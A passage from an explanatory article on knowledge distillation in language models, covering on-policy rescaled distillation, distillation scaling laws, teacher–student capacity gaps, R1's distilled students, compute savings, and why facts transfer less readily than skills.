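| Option | Student now | RL update | Part along teacher's direction | Rest | OPRD update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 60% | +0.40 | +0.40 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Expand | 5% | −0.05 | −0.20 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Guess | 35% | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.45 |

If RL had made the teacher less likely to factor, *d* and *u* would both change sign, so their product would stay the same and the OPRD update would still favour factoring. The teacher supplies an axis, and the verifier determines the student's direction along it. The student can therefore learn faster when the teacher's shift is useful, without having to follow it when it is bad.

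The verifier's optimum stays where it was because OPRD adds nothing of its own. In symbols, the new update is

*g* + λ*ud*, where *u* = *d* · *g*

If *g* is zero, so is *u*, and the new update is zero. Conversely, if the new update is zero, its component along *d*, which is (1 + λ)*u*, is also zero. Then *u* must be zero, and so must *g*. The new update is therefore zero exactly where *g* is. A loss that rewards resemblance to the teacher would keep updating the student even where *g* is zero.

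The new update also moves at least as far as ordinary RL in the direction that the verifier favours. Its product with *g* is |*g*|² + λ*u*², which is at least the |*g*|² of ordinary RL. In the example, the product is 0.405, compared with 0.285 for ordinary RL.

Park and colleagues prove this for the logits of one fixed answer, not for the network's weights. Because all tokens share the same weights, their gradients may cancel out at an optimum. If OPRD enlarges some of these gradients more than others, they may no longer cancel.

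The teacher did affect some students' final accuracy. On a puzzle about rotating coloured cubes, the teacher's answers had become much shorter during RL, so its shift favoured short answers. The student's answers also shrank quickly, and its accuracy stalled at 52.5%, lower than with RL alone. When the researchers used a later checkpoint as the reference, after most of the shortening, the student reached 89.5%.

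OPRD enlarges updates that agree with the teacher from the start of training, but gradually starts enlarging those that oppose it over 30 to 75 training steps. This is because, early in training, a right answer from a weak student often contains poor reasoning steps, which enlarging the opposing updates can reinforce. Enlarging only the agreeing updates raised scores quickly at first, but answers then became too long and scores fell. Enlarging only the opposing updates reduced accuracy to almost zero.

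### What the rescaling achieved

In the main tests, 4B teachers guided 8B students in mathematics and logic puzzles. The students reached their teachers' level with 33–67% fewer updates than with RL alone, and then kept improving. Students trained with plain on-policy distillation improved quickly but levelled off near the teacher's score.

The last three columns of the next table average five checkpoints from each run, so they reflect both how fast the student learned and how good it became.

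| Task and sizes | Student before | Teacher | RL alone | On-policy distillation | OPRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B to 8B | 26.0 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 51.9 |
| Mathematics, 4B to 8B, base models | 15.0 | 20.5 | 20.9 | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Puzzles, 4B to 8B | 5.0 | 44.7 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 55.2 |
| Programming, 8B to 14B | 27.7 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 40.1 |
| Visual tasks with tools, 3B to 7B | 54.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 67.5 |

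The first row probably overstates the effect. Its students came from a model with a "thinking" mode. The researchers had switched that mode off, but longer answers may have brought some of the reasoning back and caused sudden jumps in the scores. With base models, which have had only pretraining and are less prone to this, OPRD's lead over RL alone shrank from 12.5 points to 3.5. Every result also comes from a single training run, because repeating the runs would have cost too much.

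On the puzzles, where the students started from base models, the lead was still 13 points. Even a teacher that solved only 29% of the liar-and-truth-teller puzzles helped its student reach about 88%. The method also merged four 4B puzzle specialists into one 8B student, which averaged 58.8 and outscored each specialist in its own field. RL on the same mixture of puzzles produced an average of 47.7.

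Park and colleagues compared several ways of using a 4B teacher on one mathematics competition and two kinds of puzzle. The teachers averaged 44.0 and the students started at 13.2.

| What the 8B student takes from the teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (RL alone) | 45.4 |
| Its token probabilities (on-policy distillation) | 45.7 |
| Its correct solutions, as training text | 48.6 |
| Its attempts, mixed into the student's early RL | 54.2 |
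| Its policy shift, as a reward (Direct-OPD) | 37.8 |
| Its policy shift, added to the starting student (W2S-OPD) | 49.2 |
| Its policy shift, to rescale RL updates (OPRD) | 60.8 |

Direct-OPD did worse than RL alone here, the opposite of what Feng and colleagues found. Park and colleagues kept the settings from the original paper, although the best settings vary between pairs of models. Their teachers had also received only 75 to 105 RL updates. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a teacher with 300 steps of RL passed on a weaker shift than teachers with 900 or more. So the low score may be due more to undertrained teachers and untuned settings than to the method.

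OPRD doesn't help when all of a student's attempts at a problem fail, because the RL update it enlarges is then zero. In a test with an 8B teacher and a 1.7B student whose puzzle answers were mostly invalid, OPRD stayed below 20%, while plain on-policy distillation reached 40.5%. A large successor is less likely to start so badly, but it could on very hard tasks. A short period of ordinary distillation beforehand might be enough for some of its attempts to succeed.

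### Counting the teacher's own training

The 33–67% saving doesn't count the RL used to train the teacher. The mathematics teacher was trained for 75 updates and most of the puzzle teachers for 105. If the compute per update is proportional to model size, these are equivalent to about 38 and 53 updates of the 8B student.

Suppose RL alone takes 90 updates to bring the student to the teacher's level. OPRD would need 30 to 60 updates, each about 12% slower because the teacher and its reference model also have to process the student's answers. Including the teacher's training raises the total to the equivalent of 71–105 updates in mathematics and 86–120 on the puzzles, which removes most or all of the saving.

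OPRD's students reached higher scores than RL alone had by the end of the run. But a fair comparison would also give RL alone the compute used to train the teacher, which in mathematics means about 205 updates instead of 150. Park and colleagues don't report such a run. The extra compute is larger in programming, where the 8B teacher trained for 435 updates. These took about as much compute as 249 updates of the 14B student, which itself trained for only 150.

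Feng and colleagues counted the teacher's training in one of their comparisons. RL took about 160 hours on 32 graphics processors for the 1.5B model and about 320 hours for the 7B model. Transferring the shift to the 7B model added about 4 hours on 8 processors. The route through the small model therefore used about 5,150 processor-hours, compared with 10,240 for direct RL. It also produced higher AIME 2025 scores than direct RL had reached after a similar length of time. This is the best evidence that transfer can still save compute when the teacher's training is counted, although it comes from one student and one benchmark.

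Another of their comparisons is less fair because it leaves out the time spent on the teacher's RL. They report that Direct-OPD brought a 1.7B student to 58.3% on AIME 2024 in about 4 hours on 8 processors, which is comparable to the result of a project that ran RL directly on 32 processors for at least a week.

That RL should count if the developer trained a small teacher only to train one successor. If the developer had already trained the predecessor to serve customers, using it as a teacher requires no extra RL, provided the developer kept the checkpoint from before RL. The same shift can also help several successors, as it did for three of Feng and colleagues' students, so only part of the RL needs to be counted toward each.

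Park and colleagues experimented only with students of up to 14 billion parameters. They suggest that the saving could be greater for much larger models, where each RL update takes more compute, and that each successor could teach the next. They have not yet tested either idea.

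## How much data and compute does a teacher save?

A developer might use a teacher to save training tokens, parameters, compute or calendar time, but saving one doesn't guarantee saving another. For example, a student may need half as many tokens but almost as much compute, because the teacher must process those tokens too. The savings also depend on whether the teacher's own training counts.

### Predicting the student's loss

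Busbridge and colleagues measured the savings in pretraining. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text, and used 697 distillation runs to fit a formula that predicts the student's loss on real text. The students learned only from their teachers' soft targets.

It builds on a simpler formula for models trained without a teacher:

ordinary loss = 1.220 + (3,355 / N^0.408 + 18,186 / D^0.431)^0.452

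N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.220 is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training set were, because text is never fully predictable. The first fraction shrinks as the model gets larger, and the second shrinks as the training set grows.

For a distilled student, the formula is

student's loss = T + T^−2.549 × M × (2,243 / N^0.321 + 24,181 / D^0.637)^0.764

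where M = [1 + (T / 1.315S)^11.1]^−47.0

- T is the teacher's loss. A student with unlimited size and data would copy its teacher exactly and end up at T. Everything after T measures how far a real student falls short.
- T^−2.549 grows as the teacher gets better, since a better teacher is harder to copy.
- S is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. M is close to 1 when the teacher is far ahead of that level and falls towards 0 as the two come together.
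- The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens.

For example, a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher might train on 36.4 billion tokens, and a 546-million-parameter student on 10.9 billion. The ordinary formula gives T = 2.25 and S = 2.51. The three factors after T are 0.126, 0.522 and 2.62. Adding their product, 0.17, to T gives a predicted loss of 2.42. The researchers measured 2.42 in a run with models of these two sizes, although they don't state its token budget. Lowering the loss from 2.51 to 2.42 raises the probability that the student typically assigns to the right token from 8.1% to 8.9%.

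The formula's predictions were usually within about 1% of the measured loss, even for students stronger than those used to fit it. The teacher's size and training data matter only through its loss, T, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as useful as a large one trained briefly if their losses are equal. But the formula adds only positive terms to T, so it can never predict that a student will have a lower loss than its teacher. Some real students did, and the formula can only approximate those runs.

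### Turning saved tokens into saved compute

Without a teacher, the 546-million-parameter student would need about 26 billion tokens to reach 2.42. The teacher therefore saves it more than half of those tokens. But the teacher was itself trained on 36.4 billion tokens, so only a developer who already has the teacher saves data.

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and producing soft targets takes the teacher roughly two.

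| What the developer pays for | Operations (× 10¹⁹) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training to a loss of 2.42 | 8.4 |
| Distillation, student's training only | 3.6 |
| Distillation, plus the teacher's soft targets | 7.5 |
| Distillation, plus the teacher's soft targets and pretraining | 47.3 |

The student's own training takes 57% less compute, but producing the soft targets uses up most of that saving. If the developer also has to train the teacher, the total compute is more than five times that of ordinary training.

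Storing a teacher's soft targets and reusing them for several students can make up for the compute the teacher uses. On these figures, it would take about ten such students to save as much compute as the teacher uses. But the targets can take up too much storage. With the researchers' vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the full probabilities take up 129 kilobytes per token of text, or 1.4 petabytes for the student's 10.9 billion tokens. Busbridge and colleagues found that storing probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens at each position made students worse. When a student trained on these reduced targets also learned from the real text, with 70% of the weight on the teacher, its loss was statistically indistinguishable from that of full distillation.

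They found that distillation is generally more efficient than ordinary training only when two conditions hold. The teacher must already exist or have other uses, such as serving customers or teaching more students, and the student's budget of tokens or compute must be below a threshold that rises with the student's size. If the only aim is one model of a given size, training a teacher first always gives a worse result for the same total compute.

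The threshold exists because ordinary training keeps improving as data are added. In the example, the formula would give 2.31 with or without the teacher if the student trained on 128 billion tokens instead of 10.9 billion. A better teacher would still help at that point, but with unlimited data the best possible teacher only matches ordinary training, and any other teacher leaves the student worse off.

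In the researchers' runs, students larger than their teachers and trained only to imitate them surpassed those teachers only when distillation data was limited. With enough data, the students' loss rose again until it matched the teacher's, because a larger student can eventually copy everything its teacher does, including the teacher's mistakes.

### When a stronger teacher is worse

The formula also describes the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, T falls but the student's shortfall grows, and beyond some point the shortfall grows faster than T falls. The table gives the formula's predictions for a 198-million-parameter student, with each teacher trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

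| Student's training tokens | No teacher | 546M teacher | 1.82B teacher | 7.75B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 2.79 | 2.67 | 2.60 | 2.54 |
| 128 billion | 2.48 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.47 |

The largest teacher is best with 4 billion tokens, but with 128 billion the middle one is best and the smallest does harm. The difference between 2.45 and 2.47 is within the formula's margin of error, but Busbridge and colleagues also saw the reversal directly in their runs. The KL divergence between student and teacher always increased as the teacher got better, so stronger teachers were harder to match. The researchers conclude that the gap is in learning ability, which includes both the model's size and how well training can find a good solution. Song and Zheng point out that changing the student's training budget can therefore change which teacher is best.

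An older rule is based on size alone. In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the best teacher was about 2.5 times the student's size. They fitted this rule to models under 3 billion parameters, then tested it on larger ones. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 22.5 on a reading test after learning from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, but only 18.9 with a 13-billion-parameter teacher. Busbridge and colleagues treat the rule as a special case that holds when every teacher has trained on the most efficient number of tokens for its size.

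*Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a developer can sometimes get more from a strong teacher by changing how the student computes. The researchers trained a 0.4-billion-parameter student with five teachers. Its prediction error was 0.896 bits per byte of text without a teacher, 0.871 with the 1.3- or 2.0-billion-parameter teacher, and slightly worse, at 0.873, with the 3.9-billion-parameter one. They then changed the student so that its final internal state for each token fed into its processing of the next, which added only about 3% more parameters. After this change, larger teachers no longer gave worse results, and the error fell from 0.860 with the smallest teacher to 0.851 with the largest. The differences are tiny, and the researchers don't claim that they are statistically significant.

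In on-policy distillation, the problem can get worse as an answer goes on. In *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used a 30-billion-parameter teacher to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Late in the student's answers, the two models' predictions still differed, but the teacher's scores no longer distinguished clearly between the tokens the student was likely to write. Ignoring the teacher's scores after that point raised the student's average from 36.8% to 40.1%.

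The best source of guidance also depends on the student's size and the task. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) compared the update each teacher would cause with the update that would most improve the student's chance of answering correctly. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student on a reading test, larger models gave better guidance than a copy of the student that could see a correct solution. They had no such advantage on a broad knowledge test or for a 0.6-billion-parameter student. Summarising the solution nearly doubled the quality of the copy's guidance for the larger student but slightly reduced it for the smaller one, which may need every step written out. These results describe single updates, not fully trained students.

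The capacity gap may matter less in practice than this suggests. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated an earlier comparison of teachers on mathematics problems, but also tested the students before distillation. In most cases distillation had made the students worse, so the earlier comparison had mostly shown which teacher reduced their performance less.

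They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. Distillation consistently helped on 11 of them when the teachers had 14 and 72 billion parameters. Eight of those 11 showed some sign of a capacity gap, in which the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher. But when one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did at least as well, mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more correct examples. A developer can reasonably start with the most accurate teacher available, provided it checks that the student has improved.

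### R1's smaller students

DeepSeek's experiments with R1 show how many parameters a student can do without. The company trained Qwen models of several sizes on the set of about 800,000 examples it had used for R1 itself. It used ordinary training on the text, with no RL. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these scores:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
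| 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The loss depends heavily on the test. The smallest student scored 13 points below R1 on MATH-500 but 51 points below it on AIME, which has harder problems. It still beat GPT-4o on AIME, 28.9% to 9.3%. On GPQA's science questions, it scored far below GPT-4o's 49.9% and not much better than guessing among four options.

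The choice of starting model matters as well as its size. A 70-billion-parameter Llama student trained on the same examples scored 70.0% on AIME, lower than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student.

A student with far fewer parameters than its teacher may still save little compute. R1 has 671 billion parameters, 21 times as many as the 32B student, but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. The 32B student therefore needs far less memory than R1 but does nearly as much arithmetic per token, while the smaller students save both memory and arithmetic.

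Training these students took very little compute by the standards of large models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the 800,000 examples contain about 4 billion tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter model, one pass over them takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ operations, about one five-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for R1's training. But this comparison leaves out the pretraining of the Qwen models, which had already learned language and basic mathematics before the examples taught them to reason at length.

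### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tried RL directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model did worse than the distilled one on every test.

| Benchmark | RL on the 32B model | 32B student of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

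With smaller models, RL sometimes failed. In early trials on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models' answers got longer but more repetitive. In a later trial, RL brought a different 7-billion-parameter model to 22.3%, far below the 55.5% that R1's 7B student scored. R1's students could learn from solutions that small models would rarely have found by themselves.

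This comparison doesn't count the RL that produced R1, and it tests only one RL recipe from 2025. It shows that copying a strong reasoner is better than repeating RL on a small model, but not that distillation can replace RL. DeepSeek expects that further advances may still require stronger base models and more RL.

On-policy distillation gives a more direct measure of the compute saved. Thinking Machines cites an experiment by Alibaba's Qwen team, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model on text written by a teacher and then compared two ways of continuing the training.

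| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written text only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better scores with a tenth of the GPU hours (the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours each one ran). The hours don't include the teacher's training.

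Thinking Machines also estimates that further training on teacher-written text would have required solutions to about 2 million prompts, instead of 400,000, to match the ten-point improvement on AIME that its own student got from on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation took 9 times less compute than that if the solutions already existed, and about 30 times less if the teacher still had to write them. These figures are less certain than Qwen's because the company extrapolated from smaller amounts of data instead of running the larger experiment.

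In another test, Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RL and then distilled the result back into the original model. Distillation reached the same level in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL. Because distillation could also use shorter answers and smaller batches, the company estimates that it needed 50 to 100 times less compute. But distillation required the RL-trained model as a teacher, so the saving applies only to each later model that learns the skill, not to the first.

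A teacher saves data and compute mainly because the student gets feedback on every token instead of once per answer. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds that large developers all justify on-policy distillation this way. Thinking Machines adds that most of the compute in RL goes to searching for a good strategy. Once one model has found that strategy, another can learn it without going through the intermediate ones.

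A teacher can also reduce the number of problems a developer has to collect. Thinking Machines repeated its distillation test with a single mathematics problem. The student wrote 5,120 answers to it for the teacher to score, and roughly matched the teacher on AIME. Practising one problem this much with RL often just teaches the model to memorise the answer. The student started from the same base model as its teacher, so this probably shows how little data it takes to pass on a change made by RL. A student that lacked the underlying knowledge would need much more data.

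### How large is the saving across many tasks?

The largest savings appear on narrow tests, mostly in mathematics. Epoch AI sought a broader figure by estimating how much pretraining compute a model would have needed to match R1's Qwen students without distillation. The saving was several orders of magnitude on MATH but only several-fold on GPQA. Because the result varied so much between benchmarks, Epoch AI also looked at models that kept most of their abilities across many tasks.

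Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on six times fewer tokens. At a fixed model size, that means about six times less training compute. But distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it reduced compute by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models provide further evidence. Based on their speed, Epoch AI thinks they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller models do much worse on some benchmarks.

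From this, Epoch AI weakly concludes that distillation can make broad training several times more efficient, but probably not ten times. The estimate mixes a saving in tokens with a saving in parameters, and neither includes the cost of the teacher. Epoch AI also gives four caveats:

- Students lose more ability as they get smaller. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills.
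- Developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, so high scores can hide weaknesses elsewhere, especially in factual knowledge.
- Leading companies can keep their strongest models private, which limits what rivals can gain.
- To reason well across many kinds of task, a model probably still needs large-scale RL of its own.

### Calendar time

Using fewer GPU hours shortens a project only if a shortage of processors was slowing it down. On 256 processors used with perfect efficiency, Qwen's RL would take 70 hours and its distillation about 7. A company with ten times as many processors could in principle finish the RL in 7 hours, but training steps have to run one after another, and each RL step usually has to wait for the model to finish its answers. On-policy distillation needs fewer steps, and the teacher can score an answer before it is complete. Distillation may therefore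 save time even for a developer with plenty of compute.

But the student can't start learning until there is a teacher. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new training run might take. A developer that began such a run on the day a rival released its model would finish three months later, even if the run needed little compute, and the rival could have spent those months training its next model.

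## What can a successor not learn without the original data?

The savings from distillation apply only to what the teacher has learned and its outputs reveal. A successor can work out some of the rest for itself, but not facts about the world that the teacher never learned.

### Why computing can't supply missing facts

If a student learns only from its teacher's outputs, information about the world reaches it through a chain:

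world → training data → teacher → outputs → student

Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that this quantity cannot grow along the chain:

I(world; student) ≤ I(world; outputs) ≤ I(world; teacher) ≤ I(world; training data)

Suppose a village's mayor is one of eight equally likely people, so identifying the mayor takes 3 bits. If the teacher's training data only narrowed the choice to four, the teacher has 1 of those bits. A student that learns only from the teacher's answers can't name the mayor correctly more than 25% of the time, however many answers it studies.

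A student can still score higher than its teacher. In the earlier example, the teacher was right just 40% of the time, but its probabilities already identified the right answer, and the student only made better use of them.

The inequality also assumes that the student has no other source of information. Most successors pretrain on text of their own, and an answer key or a laboratory measurement can add more later. This is one reason mixing in real text helps when the teacher is weak.

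### What computing can supply

AlphaZero, a later relative of AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules of chess and ended up with megabytes of knowledge about openings and tactics in its weights. Yet the rules already determine the best move in every position, so in the inequality's terms a program that knows them has nothing left to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) traces this puzzle to the standard theory's assumption that the learner has unlimited computing power.

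Their alternative measure, epiplexity, sets a limit. For a dataset X and a time limit T, consider every program P that can calculate the probability of the data within T. The best program minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1 / P(X))

The first term is the number of bits needed to write the program down, and the second is the number needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that a learner with this much compute can extract. The second term measures what still looks random to that learner. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a very short one that gives heads and tails equal probability.

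Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so eight bits specify the rule. The researchers trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps.

| Rule | Progress in training | Apparent randomness | Epiplexity |
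|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Levels off quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | Highest | Almost none |
| 54 | Continues with more compute | Medium | High |

With unlimited compute, all three tasks are equally simple, because a program can apply the rule 48 times. But rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide. A model without enough compute for the full simulation can learn how these patterns behave, and describing that behavior takes far more than eight bits. Rule 30 also requires a lot of computing, but the models could learn nothing from its results.

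The starting row is like the mayor's name, because practicing with rule 54 can't reveal a row the model hasn't seen. The final row is like a mathematical proof, because it follows from what the model already has but may take a lot of work to find. A teacher that has done this work can pass on the result, or a successor can do the work itself. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

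The more rigorous way to estimate epiplexity is a form of distillation. A student trains on text sampled from a teacher, and the KL divergence between them is roughly the number of bits needed to send the student each new sample. The bits sent over the whole of training are enough to reconstruct the finished student.

### Students learn only where developers ask

Even a fact that the teacher knows reaches the student only if some prompt brings it out. Suppose one prompt in a million brings out a particular fact. A random set of 100,000 prompts then has about a 10% chance of including one, a million prompts have a 63% chance, and 3 million have a 95% chance. Coverage matters less for skills, because a student can learn to add from a small sample of sums, whereas it has to learn the name of each village's mayor separately.

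In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) compared broad and targeted prompts by training open-weight LLaMA models on two sets of ChatGPT's answers. The broad set contained conversations that people had shared online. The targeted set contained 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

| Training on ChatGPT's answers | 7B model's score | 13B model's score |
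|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the targeted questions closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger model and ChatGPT, while training on the much bigger broad collection made both models worse. But the 6,000 targeted questions probably covered few of the facts in the test, so much of the gain may have come from learning to give short factual answers using knowledge the models already had.

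In data-free distillation, the developer has the teacher but none of its training inputs. For an image classifier, a program can generate substitutes, for example by searching for images that the teacher classifies confidently or on which teacher and student disagree. Hinton and colleagues' digit experiment withheld only part of the data. The student was trained without any images of 3s but still recognised 87% of them. It had real images of the other nine digits, which made the task much easier than having no real data.

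Language models can write their own inputs. Gudibande and colleagues started the targeted set with only ten real questions and answers, and ChatGPT wrote the rest, so a developer may need very little real data to cover one narrow field. This doesn't show how far a student would get with no real data, because ChatGPT took its subject from the ten examples and LLaMA had already been pretrained on a large amount of text. A teacher that chose its own subjects would also tend to miss the rare ones, much as happens in model collapse.

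### Copying the style without the knowledge

Training on the broad collection didn't improve the student models' scores on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general knowledge, and neither did adding more training data. The models had looked successful at first because crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model did the same 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, about as often as a second ChatGPT answer did. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. The students were poorly calibrated, because they sounded as sure as their teacher but were wrong more often. Gudibande and colleagues warn that training a model on answers it doesn't know may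 teach it to guess.

Their broader conclusion, that imitation does little for problem-solving, is out of date, because R1's students later improved greatly at mathematics through imitation alone. Those students started from better models and trained on more than 25 times as much text, most of which included full reasoning. The warning about how people judge students is still relevant. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that most research still assumes a student that matches its teacher on the main measure has kept the teacher's other abilities. Developers therefore need to test factual knowledge, calibration and performance on unfamiliar tasks separately.

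### Facts are harder to pass on than skills

Experiments in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) help explain why distilled models are often weak on facts. They covered the training between pretraining and the final stages. On the facts the teacher was least certain about, distillation pushed the student towards the right token only about half as hard as ordinary training did. The distilled students also fell furthest behind on those facts.

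As in the tea example, suppose a document contains a name to which the student assigns a probability of 2% and the teacher 50%. Ordinary training pushes the name up in proportion to 100% − 2%, or 98 points, while distillation uses 50% − 2%, or 48 points. If the developer stores only the teacher's most likely tokens, a rare name may not be among them. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) identifies this as one reason why storing only those tokens can be worse than ordinary training.

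Distilled students memorise less. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a student trained on web text memorised 0.07% of its examples, compared with 0.17% for the same model trained without a teacher and 0.33% for the teacher. This was mostly an advantage, because the student predicted new text better than the model without a teacher, and memorising less also reduces the risk of leaking private text. But if a fact appears only once in the training data, a model may have to memorise it to learn it.

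On-policy distillation also has trouble teaching facts, because the student learns from text it writes itself. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter student on calculations that required recalling four-digit numbers from memory. After training with reverse KL, the student followed every step in the right format but used wrong numbers, such as 0135 instead of 8135. When trained with ordinary KL on the same teacher, it used the right numbers.

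A simplified calculation shows how large the difference can be. Assume that each number is a single token, that the student considers all 10,000 numbers equally likely, and that the teacher gives the right one a probability of 99%. Ordinary KL pushes the right number up with a strength of 0.99. Reverse KL pushes it up with a strength of about 0.0014, roughly 700 times weaker, because it multiplies the push by the student's own probability for that number, which is 0.0001.

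But learning facts did not give the student new skills. The same researchers gave nested calculations to a student that had learned the numbers. It recalled the numbers correctly but worked from left to right, ignoring the nesting. On-policy distillation from a teacher that followed the right order fixed this. A developer who wants a student to learn both facts and skills may need to use teacher-written text for the facts and on-policy practice for the skills.

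Patterns of reasoning can transfer even when the answers are wrong. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on long solutions that reached wrong answers, then tested it on the same problems. Its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, almost as high as the 36.4% it reached when trained on correct solutions. If it had mainly memorised the answers, its accuracy should have collapsed.

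### Does distillation add abilities that RL doesn't?

Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn new kinds of reasoning through RL or needs a teacher for them. The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

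Models trained by RL did better than their starting models when given one attempt at each problem, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, RL raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but doesn't teach it to solve new ones.

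The starting models could have guessed some of their correct answers, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. In school mathematics, the starting model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked.

A 7-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 beat the model it started from, no matter how many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that a teacher can pass on new patterns of reasoning, although they tested only one distilled student.

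In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that the teacher supplied knowledge. They compared R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student with one they trained only on a strong teacher's solutions to problems that the starting model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. Their student's score on a mathematics test rose from 60% to 68% with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts it did no better than the starting model.

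With 256 attempts per problem, R1's student solved 70.0% of AIME 2025, while the starting model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512 attempts. The difference is only four problems out of 30. R1's student had also trained on about 800,000 examples, while the other student had trained on at most 30,000, so we can't tell from this comparison whether R1's student gained new knowledge or just had more practice on a wider range of problems.

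Kim and colleagues also found signs that RL does more than make a model repeat what it could already do. Training the starting model on its own correct solutions raised its test score only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training it on solutions from the RL-trained version raised the score to 74.2%, close to that version's 74.8%. The solutions written after RL were evidently better training data, even though both models could solve almost all the same problems given enough attempts.

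*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defends RL more directly and argues that pass@256 doesn't show what RL adds. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it in 256. Further practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it stops solving other problems. In the paper's 7-billion-parameter model, extending training from 5 to 20 passes over the data raised pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

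During training, the model became able to solve some problems it had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Luck explains some of these changes. A problem with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success per attempt has a 77% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts and a 23% chance of being solved in the next 256. More convincing evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. Its pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Their version of RL penalises wrong attempts even when none succeeds, so the model can still learn something from problems it fails every time.

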